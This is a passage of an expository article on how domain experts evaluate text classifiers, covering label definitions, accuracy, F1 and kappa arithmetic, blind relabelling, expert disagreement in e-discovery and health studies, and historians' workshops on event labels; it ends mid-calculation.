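# How domain experts evaluate text classifiers: comparing practitioners' reading of labels with model outputs

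## What a label means and what an accuracy score leaves out

A text classifier assigns one or more labels from a fixed list to a piece of text. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, online platforms use them to find hate speech, and a social-work agency might use one to pick out case notes that mention a drug or alcohol problem. Developers usually compare a classifier's labels with labels that people have given to the same texts, and report how well the two sets match as a single score. In expert evaluation, people who rely on the same distinctions in their own work, such as clinicians, historians, social workers or policy officials, examine the model's labels and errors and judge whether the labelling is useful for that work.

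### Trained models and prompted models

For a long time, building a text classifier meant training a model on texts that people had labelled until its outputs matched their labels. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) notes that such classifiers fix their label set at training time, so adding a category requires new examples and retraining. Some of these label sets are very large. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) deals with coding business descriptions into 664 classes of economic activity, which is hard even for a human expert because the boundaries between classes are blurry and many descriptions are incomplete.

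A prompted language model needs no labelled examples. The developer writes instructions instead, often by pasting in a codebook, the document in which social scientists define their categories. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, print such a prompt for classifying news reports about political violence in Pakistan. It includes an instruction to act as an expert political scientist and, for each of twelve labels, a name, a short definition, notes on what does and does not count, and examples of both. It ends with the news report and a reminder to answer with a label name only. Software takes the first valid label name in the output as the classification. This codebook defines a riot as a clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent, with no state force on either side, so a mob that beats up police officers is labelled a "violent political demonstration". A developer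 can edit that rule in a minute, but the model's labels may not change accordingly.

### Three things called "the label"

The word "label" has at least three meanings. It can mean the written definition of a category, or a practitioner's working sense of that category, which comes from training, past cases and talk with colleagues. It can also mean the pattern a model has learned, which is whatever features of a text lead it to output that label. Ideally these coincide, but researchers have found gaps between them.

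Projects can use the same label name but define it differently. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks that all have a category for protest. ACLED, a dataset on armed conflict, requires at least three participants and excludes events in which the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes violent protests. ACLED leaves out labour strikes, while an event-coding scheme called CAMEO makes them a subclass of protest. The correct label for a sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows therefore depends on the project.

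Coders' working sense of a label can include much that the written definition leaves out. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for statements about European Council summits, with labels such as "credit-claiming" and "blame-shifting". After several rounds of training, coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The figures come from different teams, so differences other than training may explain part of the gap. A language model is in the position of the second group, because it gets the codebook without the conversations coders have during training.

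In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the written definition of a label or the pattern they have already learned for it. They moved every definition in a codebook to a different label, so that the text defining a rally might appear under "march". On protest news, the small model Mistral-7B kept to the original mapping in 55.80% of cases and followed the moved definitions in 10.75%. Further training on human-labelled examples improved its ordinary scores and strengthened the original mapping, but did not reliably improve how often it followed the definitions. In a smaller test on the same dataset, a model ten times larger did somewhat better, following the definitions in 24.5% of cases and the original mapping in 57.0%.

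Nobody scrambles a codebook like this in real use, and a human coder might balk at it too, but the test does show that a correct label is poor evidence that the model applied the rule. Studies with milder changes support the same conclusion. In political event coding, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, raised the average score of four small models from 0.457 to 0.633 by replacing bare label names with a detailed codebook. But reversing the order of the entries, without changing their wording, changed 21.2% of the labels. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found that definitions, examples and automatic prompt refinement together corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when asked to detect toxic language from the task name alone. Giving the models a definition from the wrong dataset changed their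 labels but did not lower their stated confidence. None of these tests included the strongest models of 2026, which may well follow definitions more closely.

Researchers have also tried to recover the learned pattern automatically. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where an investigator can send sentences to an undocumented classifier but sees only the labels it returns. The software writes sentences around dictionary words, keeps those that receive a given label, generates variations on them and selects a representative set. A language model then summarizes the set in a word or two. New sentences generated from these sets received the expected label 92.24% of the time, averaged over five classifiers.

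The summaries vary in quality. Those for an emotion classifier include "joy, cheerfulness" and "fear, danger", which are about right, but the one for legitimate email is "brightness, cleanliness". Du and colleagues also tried the method on a classifier uploaded to a public model repository without any description. They concluded that its two labels stood for negative and positive sentiment, and the sample sentences support this. But when they compared the positive label with the emotion classifier's categories, the nearest one was anger. The 92% figure measures whether a classifier is consistent with itself. Only a user can judge whether the pattern is the one they need, and the method doesn't involve users.

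### How the scores work

Suppose a developer scores a model on 1,000 case notes by comparing its output with human labels, called reference labels (many papers call them gold labels or ground truth). The reference labels mark 50 of the notes as mentioning a substance problem. Accuracy is the share of all notes on which the model and the reference labels agree. A model that never flags a note agrees with the reference labels on the other 950, so its accuracy is 95% even though it misses all 50 marked notes.

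Now suppose a second model flags 60 notes, 40 of them correctly. It has 40 true positives, 20 false positives, 10 false negatives (the notes it missed) and 930 true negatives. Its accuracy is 97%, hardly better than that of the useless model. Other measures separate the two:

- Precision is the share of the model's flags that match the reference: 40 / (40 + 20) = 0.67.
- Recall is the share of the reference positives that the model finds: 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80.
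- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.73. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

When there is more than one label, each has its own F1. Macro F1 averages these scores equally, while weighted F1 weights each label by how common it is. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance using the formula (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is what two labellers would reach if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. For the second model, expected agreement is 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.896, and kappa is (0.97 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.71.

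| Measure | Model that never flags | Model that flags 60 notes, 40 correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Precision | undefined (no flags) | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "substance problem" | 0 | 0.73 |
| Macro F1 over both labels | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Weighted F1 over both labels | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.71 |

Weighted F1 is almost as insensitive as accuracy to errors on the rare label here, because the common label gets most of the weight. Kappa can also make human agreement look much worse than the raw figure does. Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, report that two reviewers who sorted 51 records into "keep" and "drop" agreed on 36 of them, or 71%, with a kappa of only 0.11. Both had put most records in the same category, so they would have agreed on about two thirds by chance.

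A text can often carry several labels at once, and F1 counts a missing label the same as an extra one. If a social worker labels a note "housing trouble", "debt" and "violence at home", and the model gives only the first two labels, precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. If the model gives all three labels and the social worker gives only the first two, F1 is again 0.8. A social worker would not regard those two mistakes as equal, or consider the first output 80% right.

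### What the scores leave out

All these formulas take the reference labels as given and count departures from them, so they cannot show whether the definition behind the labels suits the work. In their paper on protest, Halterman and Keith separate errors in applying a definition from errors in the definition itself. Their example is a political scientist who wants to know whether large peaceful protests encourage others to express opposition, but who asks a model only whether each article is about a protest. The model would include riots, and so would careful human coders given the same thin instruction, so the model's output and the reference labels could agree closely. In the paper's simulations, neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction afterwards removes the resulting bias.

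A missing category is just as hard to detect from a score. When no label fits a text, annotators and the model both have to choose the nearest one, and if they choose the same one, the answer counts as correct. The Pakistan codebook has a separate label for killings by drone. Halterman and Keith expected a model shown only the definition of assassination to label drone strikes as assassinations, and without the drone label in the codebook, that answer might have counted as correct. A catch-all label such as "Other" can hint at a problem if someone checks it separately. In Tai and Li's test on the same codebook, "Other" had the lowest F1 of the twelve labels, at 0.404, but it makes up only 6.5% of the corpus, so its low score has little effect on a weighted average.

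The scores also don't measure how much harm a mistake does. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking models by accuracy assumes a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally harmful. F1 also has a trade-off built into its formula. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) treats an F1 of around 0.70 as acceptable for a rare label and 0.80 as strong, which is a reasonable convention for research but doesn't account for consequences. For the case notes above, someone has to decide whether missing ten clients matters more than reading twenty notes needlessly, and the person equipped to do so is the one who handles the cases.

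The reference labels may be unreliable. Tai and Li found near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, some labeled as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on combatants. Mishra and colleagues counted forty identical texts with conflicting human labels in the training data for protest news. A model cannot match both labels. Good agreement between annotators does not guarantee reliable labels either. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), linguists in training agreed with each other most on entertainment texts, but their agreement with the senior researcher on those texts was among the lowest.

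Taking a majority vote hides such conflicts. *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026) scores its classifier against the majority label of three annotators, partly to keep very ambiguous cases from affecting the result. But those may be the cases where a practitioner most needs help. The paper also reports agreement with the classifier treated as an additional annotator, and takes the agreement among humans, an alpha of 0.61, as the practical ceiling.

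### Expert evaluation, its neighbours and its rarity

Expert evaluation is only one of several reasons people label texts. Training labels give a model examples to learn from, and they need not come from people. The classifier in *MUSES* (2026), which sorts the citations in research papers by their role, learned from 104,976 labels that another language model had produced. To test it, human annotators labelled 1,202 citations that the developers had kept out of training, and against these labels the classifier had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.93. Labelling for training or testing takes the list of categories as given, whereas experts evaluating a classifier can say that a category is wrong.

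Usability testing is related to expert evaluation, but it measures whether people can operate a tool and like using it. A caseworker may find a dashboard pleasant and quick even when half its flags are wrong. A usability test can become an expert evaluation if participants start to dispute the labels and somebody records what they dispute.

Evaluation by practitioners seems to be uncommon, although the evidence is indirect. Eicher and da Silva reviewed 421 studies, published from 2015 to 2026, that applied language processing to students' written comments on teaching. Classification metrics appeared in 279 of them, and 42 reported accuracy alone. Human evaluation appeared as a metric in only 8, although a separate count in the review found 58 studies in which people assessed summaries, recommendations or other interpretive output. A more telling comparison is that researchers in 258 studies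 at least demonstrated an output that a teacher or administrator could act on, but only 49 had the intended users evaluate it or went further, to a trial in a real institution or a measured effect. Language models did most of the coding for the review, with human checks on samples, so the exact counts may be somewhat off, but the gap between 258 and 49 is too wide for that to matter much.

Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 machine-learning conference papers from 2024 and record how each scored classifiers with two possible outputs, on text or any other data. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three conferences, although it rewards a model for flagging nothing when positive cases are rare. It appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, which is devoted to fairness and accountability.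 At the health conference CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC-ROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The survey covered only computed scores, so it doesn't show how often an expert also looked at the output.

Cost explains part of this. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) point out that benchmarks became popular because they are automatic, repeatable and cheap to scale. They add that studies with people have none of these properties, since every new model needs a new study.

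Researchers have involved experts in several ways. In blind relabelling, experts label texts without seeing the model's labels. Researchers then compare the two sets and can also see how much the experts disagree with each other. In workshops, experts use a worksheet to judge the labels one by one. In live review, officials accept or change a model's labels as part of their real work, but seeing the model's answer may influence theirs, an effect called anchoring. In error coding, experts sort disagreements between model and human by type and cause. In think-aloud sessions, people say what they are thinking while they label, and in group deliberation, experts debate what a label should mean.

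## Blind relabelling and the disagreement of experts with each other

In blind relabelling, two or more experts label the same texts without seeing the model's answers or each other's. Their labels show how often the experts agree, and a model's score is hard to interpret without that figure. A model that matches an expert on 65% of texts looks poor if experts match each other on 95%, but unremarkable if they match on 60%.

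### How to run a blind comparison

The evaluators first draw a sample of texts. They can use a random sample to estimate how well the model does on the whole collection, but it will contain few examples of rare labels. If a label applies to 5% of case notes, 200 random notes will include about ten. Evaluators therefore often divide the collection into strata, for instance by source, date or the model's label, and draw a set number of texts from each. If they oversample a stratum, they have to weight it back to its true share of the collection before reporting an overall score. They also need to include texts the model did not flag, because experts who see only flagged texts can measure precision but cannot find what the model missed.

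Next, the evaluators remove the model's labels and give the texts to at least two experts, who work from the same label definitions without conferring. They then compare the experts' labels with each other and with the model's, using the same measure on the same texts. The evaluation of Consult, a British government tool for sorting consultation responses, also includes a human baseline.

Who disagrees with whom matters as much as how often they disagree. If both experts chose one label and the model chose another, the model is probably wrong. If the experts split over a yes-or-no label, the model will always match one of them, and the problem may be in the text or the label definition.

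### Where experts split

Rashid, White and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, followed this design closely. They drew a random sample of 210 posts, stratified by forum and period, from 600 Reddit posts about weight in pregnancy. Two experts independently labelled the overall tone of each post as positive, neutral or negative. They agreed on 124 posts, or 59% (kappa 0.344). A third expert then labelled the remaining 86, and the majority label became the reference. The researchers excluded ten posts from the scoring because they received three different labels.

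Ten models then labelled 150 of the 200 posts that were left. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the reference labels on 52 posts. It erred on 29 of the 63 posts where the first two experts had disagreed (46%) and on 23 of the other 87 (26%). A later batch of 106 posts showed the same pattern, with error rates of 50% and 22%. The model has more trouble where experts disagree, but such disagreement cannot explain its 23 errors on posts that both experts had independently labelled the same way. Rashid and colleagues chose cheap models that a health-research team might realistically use, so stronger ones may make fewer such errors.

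The disputed posts give some idea of why the experts disagreed. In one, the writer celebrated a reassuring glucose test but was distressed about weight gain, and one expert labelled it positive while the other labelled it negative. In another, the writer reported a large weight gain, noted that the doctor was unconcerned and asked whether this was typical, which one expert read as neutral and the other as negative. The experts had only a general instruction to judge the overall tone, without a detailed codebook or practice round, so the study cannot show whether they disagreed because the posts were ambiguous or because the label was underspecified.

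The share of negative reference labels also suggests that the label was loose. It rose from 24% (47 of 200) in the first batch to 55% (58 of 106) in the second, although the same two experts labelled both batches under the same instruction. The two samples may really have differed that much, or the experts' idea of "negative" may have shifted between batches. Agreement within each batch would not reveal such a shift, because both experts could have changed in the same way.

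Agreement also varies a great deal from one label to the next. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication specialists, who also co-wrote the paper, rate 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. In each conversation, one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three of the four samples were stratified by earlier ratings from crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks), so that they included very good and very bad attempts at support. Across the four datasets, the specialists answered 21 questions, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or dismissed the other person's emotions, on scales of three to seven points. The paper therefore uses a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so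 a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 2 against a 3.

The median weighted kappa over the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These similar figures measure slightly different things, because Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with each other one to one but compared the model with the median of all three experts' ratings. A median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than a single expert's ratings. The variation between questions is more informative. The model tended to do well on the questions where experts agreed, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice, where agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.69 to 0.81.

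The clearest exception was the question about dismissing emotions. Pairs of experts scored between 0.35 and 0.51 on it, and the model scored only 0.17. The experts had in mind replies such as telling someone in trouble that "we all wish things were different", which treats a personal difficulty as something that happens to everybody. A service that used the model to check its volunteers' replies would probably care about this label more than most, but the model's low score on it isn't visible in the two medians.

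An F1 score would have been even less helpful. Experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on a set of questions with three-point scales and 32.0 on a set with seven-point scales, even though their weighted kappa was higher on the second set. F1 counts a 5 against a 6 as complete disagreement, and a longer scale gives experts more chances to disagree slightly.

Experts can agree with each other and still misjudge what a label is supposed to capture. For six of the empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who received the support. The experts matched these with a median kappa of 0.11, while untrained crowdworkers reached 0.33. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both rate generously out of politeness, which would raise their agreement without either group being perceptive. Even so, if the label is meant to record whether a person felt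 understood, agreement among three specialists is not sufficient evidence that it is correct.

In *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), three peer-support workers and three clinicians labelled the same 30 messages, many of which hinted at distress, self-harm or suicide without naming it. Much of the material came from Singapore, where young people use "barcode" for self-harm scars, for example. Each practitioner recorded what the writer was going through, why the writer might be saying it and how an AI system should respond, and could give several labels for each.

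Tan and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of labels that two people shared by the number that either of them used. The average was 0.507 among peer-support workers and 0.545 among clinicians. Taken alone, these figures might suggest that practitioners cannot tell a suicidal message from a harmless one. The results for single labels, on a chance-corrected measure called AC1, are very different:

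| Label | Peer-support workers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal intent | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| Distress without self-harm | 0.534 | 0.248 |
| System should give advice | 0.069 | 0.349 |
| System should refer the writer to other help | 0.231 | not quoted here |

Practitioners mostly agreed about which messages were suicidal but disagreed about what to do next. With only 30 messages, though, a high agreement score for suicidal intent may largely reflect agreement on the messages that did not show it.

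### Labelling blind, then looking

A blind label also records what an expert thought before seeing the model's answer. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-aid benefits. Four language models matched human labels on 91% to 96% of a 150-comment test set when deciding whether each comment supported or opposed the rule, but on only 41% to 70% when picking its main argument from a list of 17 that nutrition researchers had drawn up. All four chose the same argument for just 30% of the comments. An official who saw only the accuracy on support and opposition would not know that the summary of arguments depended heavily on the choice of model.

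Najera and colleagues picked 40 comments for closer study, balanced between those the models agreed on and those they disagreed on in various ways. One annotator first labelled each comment in their own words, without seeing any model output. The annotator then saw all the models' labels, each with a supporting quotation, and could keep the original label, take one of the models' or write a new one.

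The annotator changed 21 of the 40 labels. In 12 cases the new label was close in meaning to one that a model had proposed in the first round, and in the other nine it matched neither the models' first labels nor the annotator's own. For a comment by a trainee dietitian, the annotator first wrote that the proposal would improve the health of less affluent people. After reading a quotation that a model had selected from the comment, the annotator changed this to the health of the whole population because the first label now seemed too narrow. On another comment the annotator kept "food insecurity" because the models' "food access" seemed to leave something out.

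The figure of 21 out of 40 can't be attributed solely to seeing the models' labels. Nobody asked the annotator to relabel the comments a second time without them, so some changes may just be second thoughts. The sample also deliberately includes many difficult comments, and with only one annotator, we can't know how much two people would have differed in the first round.

### Difference of opinion or mistake?

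When experts disagree, evaluators have to decide what to score the model against. Many use one adjudicated label per text, as Rashid and colleagues did. This makes ordinary scoring possible, and someone who has to act on a text often needs one answer. But 76 of Rashid and colleagues' 200 reference labels (38%) depend on the third expert's casting vote, and the test excludes the ten most disputed posts. They therefore call the result a consensus reference and not the truth. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* relies even more heavily on one person, using a single senior linguist's labels for 440 sentences as its gold standard. One expert may give a model a consistent target, but such a study can't show whether a second senior linguist would have agreed.

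Najera and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both prefer to preserve the disagreement. Tan and colleagues told practitioners that there was no right answer and that "disagreement is the signal we're after". They kept a separate reference for each of the six practitioners. Because 30 messages are too few for a benchmark, they built an automated stand-in for each person and used these to label about 10,000 more. They then checked whether chatbots' replies did what each stand-in recommended. The same replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra were fully satisfactory in 64.8% of cases when checked against one peer-support worker's stand-in and in 90.5% when checked against another's.

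Part of that gap arises because some stand-ins require more things in a reply. The stand-ins also agree with each other more than the people did. AC1 on whether to give advice was 0.069 among the peer-support workers and 0.433 among their stand-ins, though on a different set of messages. So the method seems to lose some of the disagreement it is meant to preserve. A more basic objection is that preserving every label treats careless mistakes as opinions. If an expert misreads a message, the misreading becomes part of their personal standard.

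Lawyers have argued over this problem for years because they label so many documents. In American civil cases, each side must hand over the documents that bear on the other side's requests, called "responsive" documents, and government investigators can make similar demands. When Verizon took over the telephone company MCI, 225 lawyers spent about four months and $13.6 million reviewing 1.6 million documents for the Department of Justice. For *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot gave a random 5,000 of these documents to two new teams of experienced reviewers, who did not know the original decisions.

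The two teams agreed on 70% of the documents. Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer and a co-author of the paper, settled the 1,487 disputes, also without knowing the original decisions. The original review and the settled labels were both costly attempts at an authoritative answer. Of the 1,227 documents labelled responsive in at least one of them, only 216, less than a fifth, were labelled responsive in both.

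Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argue that most disagreement about responsiveness is human error rather than a difference of opinion. They illustrate this with a game in which eleven volunteers, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and picked out those that were taller than wide, without a ruler. The volunteers produced nine different answers, and some pairs agreed on as few as 12% of the letters. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Yet the height and width differed by more than 5% in every drawing, so a ruler would have settled each case. Low agreement by itself therefore does not show that a question has no right answer.

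Grossman and Cormack studied real documents from a 2009 research competition in legal search. Reviewers had labelled a large sample of documents, competing teams could appeal against their decisions, and a senior lawyer for each topic ruled on the appeals. These lawyers overturned 28.8% of the "responsive" labels and 2.6% of the "non-responsive" ones. Grossman and Cormack re-read a random sample of the documents whose labels had been overturned, and judged fewer than 10% to be arguable and the rest to be clearly responsive or clearly non-responsive. One clearly responsive document discussed shredding files, which was the subject of the request, and one clearly non-responsive document only contained the phrase "rip it to shreds".

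The 10% figure probably understates real differences of opinion. Teams presumably appealed where they expected to win, so clear mistakes would be over-represented among the overturned labels. The two people who judged which labels were arguable were also the ones making the argument. The senior lawyers had also written detailed guidelines for each topic, while the pregnancy posts had no comparable guidelines, and a post that combines relief with distress looks arguable even on a careful reading.

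How much disagreement is error therefore depends on the label. Evaluators can find out as Grossman and Cormack did, by having another expert re-read the disputed texts and mark each as clear or arguable. They can then correct the labels on the clear texts, keep both labels on the arguable ones, and score the model separately on each group. This takes more expert time than a majority vote, but evaluators don't have to assume in advance that disagreement is all noise or all informative.

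The argument continues in law, where Grossman and Cormack (2021) disputed a study that had found review by lawyers superior to reliance on software alone. They argued that when people screen a system's results, precision rises but recall falls. Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet (2021), who co-wrote the study, replied that lawyers' review significantly improves the set of documents a company hands over. Both claims could be true, since review can remove irrelevant documents while also discarding some relevant ones.

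### Human agreement as a pass mark

If experts often disagree, it may seem unfair to demand more of a model than of a person. Roitblat and colleagues turned this thought into a test. They reasoned that courts accept human review as reasonable, so software should be acceptable if it agrees with the original review at least as often as a second human team does. Two commercial systems classified the Verizon documents, and both passed. The paper's counts also allow other measures, with the original review as the reference:

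| Compared with the original review | Agreement | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 76% | 49% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Human team B | 72% | 54% | 18% | 0.15 |
| System C | 83% | 46% | 27% | 0.25 |
| System D | 84% | 53% | 29% | 0.29 |
| Marking no document as responsive | 91% | 0% | undefined | 0 |

The last row is the trouble with the test. The original lawyers had marked only about 9.5% of the documents as responsive, so a program that marked none would have beaten both human teams and both systems on agreement. The systems do keep their lead over the human teams on kappa, which counts in their favour. But each of them missed around half of the documents that the original review had found. (One company had also used the two teams' labels in its preparation, so the comparison is not fully independent.)

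A small calculation shows how a model can pass such a test and still be useless where it matters. Suppose that each text has a correct yes-or-no label and that two experts each get 20% of texts wrong, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Now take a model that is always wrong on a rare 5% of texts and always right on the rest. It agrees with an expert when both are right, or when both are wrong:

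0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

The model agrees with an expert on 77% of texts, while the experts agree with each other on 68%. By the human-level test, the model is better than a second expert, but it misses all the rare cases, which could be notes in which a child is in danger. Each expert would have caught four out of five of them.

Correcting for chance does not reliably reveal the model's failure. If the 5% are the only positive texts, the model never flags anything, and its kappa of 0 reveals the failure. But if half of all texts are positive and the 5% are those that express the problem indirectly, for instance in slang, kappa is 0.36 between the experts and 0.54 between the model and an expert, so the model passes again. Evaluators can detect the failure only if they draw a separate stratum of indirect texts and report recall on it.

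The same arithmetic shows that human agreement is not an upper limit on accuracy. A model that was right every time would agree with each of these experts on 80% of texts, while the experts agree with each other on 68%. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) makes a related point about document search. An earlier researcher had set the practical limit for search systems at 65% precision and 65% recall because people agreed at that level. Later systems have considerably exceeded it.

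Real experts' mistakes are correlated, since people tend to mislabel the same difficult texts. This raises their agreement without making them more accurate, so the 68% in the example could be higher in practice, which would make the test stricter. The test still wouldn't show which texts the model gets wrong.

In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) defend their child-protection model partly on the grounds that people also disagree. The model, small enough to run on an agency's own computers, read investigation reports already given a general substance-problem label and assigned up to seven types of substance. They argue that ambiguous reports set a "natural ceiling" on performance, and that the relevant question is whether the model stays "within the range of disagreement" between qualified people.

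The study did not measure that range because only one reviewer read the reports and judged whether the model's labels were correct. The labels were not hidden from the reviewer. The results for the common substances are still impressive. The reviewer accepted 99% or 100% of the labels for alcohol, cannabis, opioids and stimulants, and 92% of those for sedatives, but only 56% for hallucinogens and 35% for inhalants.

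Ambiguity does not explain the errors the paper describes in these two categories. In one report, "acid" meant a chemical used to prepare crack cocaine, but the model read it as LSD. In another, the model labelled tubes for snorting cocaine and heroin as evidence of inhalant abuse. Two social workers would be unlikely to disagree about either case. Perron and colleagues sensibly advise against using the two categories where precision matters. But because both substances are rare, an overall agreement figure could easily have hidden these mistakes.

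The study's design also largely fails to detect substances that the model missed, as Perron and colleagues partly acknowledge. To calculate kappa for alcohol, they combined 100 reports that the model had labelled "alcohol" with 200 in which it had detected no specific substance. If a parent used heroin and also drank, but the model detected only the heroin, the report could not be among the 200. The kappa of 1.00 for alcohol therefore does not account for such cases.

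Another part of the study suggests that the model does miss cases. Perron and colleagues ran it twice on thousands of the same reports, and its stimulant labels agreed in 92.1% of them, but most of that agreement was on reports that neither run labelled. Of the 2,131 reports that received the stimulant label in at least one run, 484 (23%) received it in only one. The reviewer had accepted 99% of stimulant labels as correct, so most of those 484 reports probably did involve stimulants, and the other run missed them. A single run therefore misses at least about a tenth of the stimulant cases. Having a second reviewer blindly relabel reports that the model had labelled with some substances but not others could have measured both the misses and how much human reviewers disagree.

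## Workshops in which experts judge labels on a worksheet

The reviewer in Perron and colleagues' study decided whether each label the model had already assigned was correct. Judging labels is quicker than assigning them, because an expert doesn't have to learn the whole list or search each text for everything that might need a label. It also suits a workshop, where a group can work through a sheet of labelled texts in an hour or two. In two workshops for historians, participants rated a model far more highly than would be expected from its test score. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions on the sheet and which labels were shown.

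### The historians' workshops

Employees of the Dutch East India Company (VOC in Dutch), which existed from 1602 to 1799, wrote home about trade, ships, local rulers and war. The Dutch research project GLOBALISE is developing software that labels the events in these handwritten documents. *Automatic Event Detection in Early Modern Dutch (VOC) documents* explains that users could then search the archive for shipwrecks, armed conflicts or the dismissal of a certain general.

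The labels apply to single words. *Applying Language Models to Archival Information Extraction* (Verkijk, 2025) gives the example of a letter about ships that left Batavia (now Jakarta) and passed through the Sunda Strait, while two others arrived from Taiwan and Japan loaded with silk and copper. The word for leaving is labelled "Leaving", the word for passing through "Translocation", the word for arriving "Arriving" and the word for loaded "Transportation". All four labels concern movement, so a reader could easily confuse them.

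In *ROBE*, Verkijk and Vossen (2026) trained a classifier on 280 pages of such documents. The training data had 70 labels. The most common, "Communication", had been given to 794 words by annotators, while one label had a single example. To keep the common labels from crowding out the rare ones, they trained separate models on groups of labels and gave priority to predictions from the models for rarer labels. They tested the result on 18 further pages. Under the strict test, a label is correct only if it gives the right type of event and correctly marks the word as the beginning or the continuation of a mention.

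At least four annotators had labelled the test pages, and they often disagreed. A majority vote could settle only 47% of the adjudications, and in about half of those the majority had decided that the word was not an event. To settle the rest, Verkijk and Vossen consulted the annotation guidelines and historians. Inel and Aroyo, in *Validation methodology for expert-annotated datasets*, also report low agreement among experts on event labels, even though researchers have written and repeatedly revised many sets of guidelines.

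Verkijk and Vossen then twice ran a workshop on machine learning for historians, using a simplified version of the model. Participants marked each of the model's labels as "useful" or "misleading". They also translated a passage of early modern Dutch as a reading test, and Verkijk and Vossen excluded one person who failed it. In a later part of the assignment, participants were asked to mark the reference labels in the same way.

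| | First workshop | Second workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Participants counted | 6 | 9 |
| Participants with at least a year of reading archives | 5 | 1 |
| Model's labels judged useful | 75% of 329 judgements | 79% of 578 judgements |
| Participants who reached the reference labels | 3 | 8 |
| Reference labels judged useful | 68% of 78 judgements | 84% of 190 judgements |

On the same pages, the model's precision in the strict test was only 0.38.

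### Useful labels and correct labels

Part of the gap arises because the test is strict. If the model labels a word "Arriving" and the reference label is "Translocation", this counts as an error, but a historian who wants to trace ships would still find the right passage. Verkijk and Vossen also scored the movement labels more leniently, accepting any movement label where the reference had a different one. Precision for the group was then 0.75, close to the participants' verdict.

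Most of the labels on the sheet were also movement labels. The published scores imply that the model labelled about 90 words on these pages, around 57 of them with movement labels. Participants therefore spent most of their time on the kind of event the model handles best, and a single percentage for all labels largely reflects those events.

Verkijk and Vossen conclude that the workshops put the low test scores in context. This is fair, but "useful" is a looser standard than "correct", and whether a label is useful depends on what the reader wants to do. The historian tracing ships can use a wrong movement label, but one counting arrivals would get a wrong total from it. A correct label can also be useless. "Communication" is the most common label, but few people would search the archive for every sentence in which someone wrote to someone else.

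The reference labels help check what participants meant by "useful". If participants had treated it as "correct", and if the reference labels were reliable, nearly all of those labels should have been judged useful. In the first workshop, about a third were not. Verkijk and Vossen take this as a sign that the texts allow several interpretations, and disagreements among the annotators support this view. But some participants may simply have misread the texts. Eight of the fifteen had no experience of reading archives, and the translation test could show that they understood the language, but not that they knew how the company traded or governed.

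The figure of 68% is also imprecise. If all 78 judgements were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 78) = 0.10

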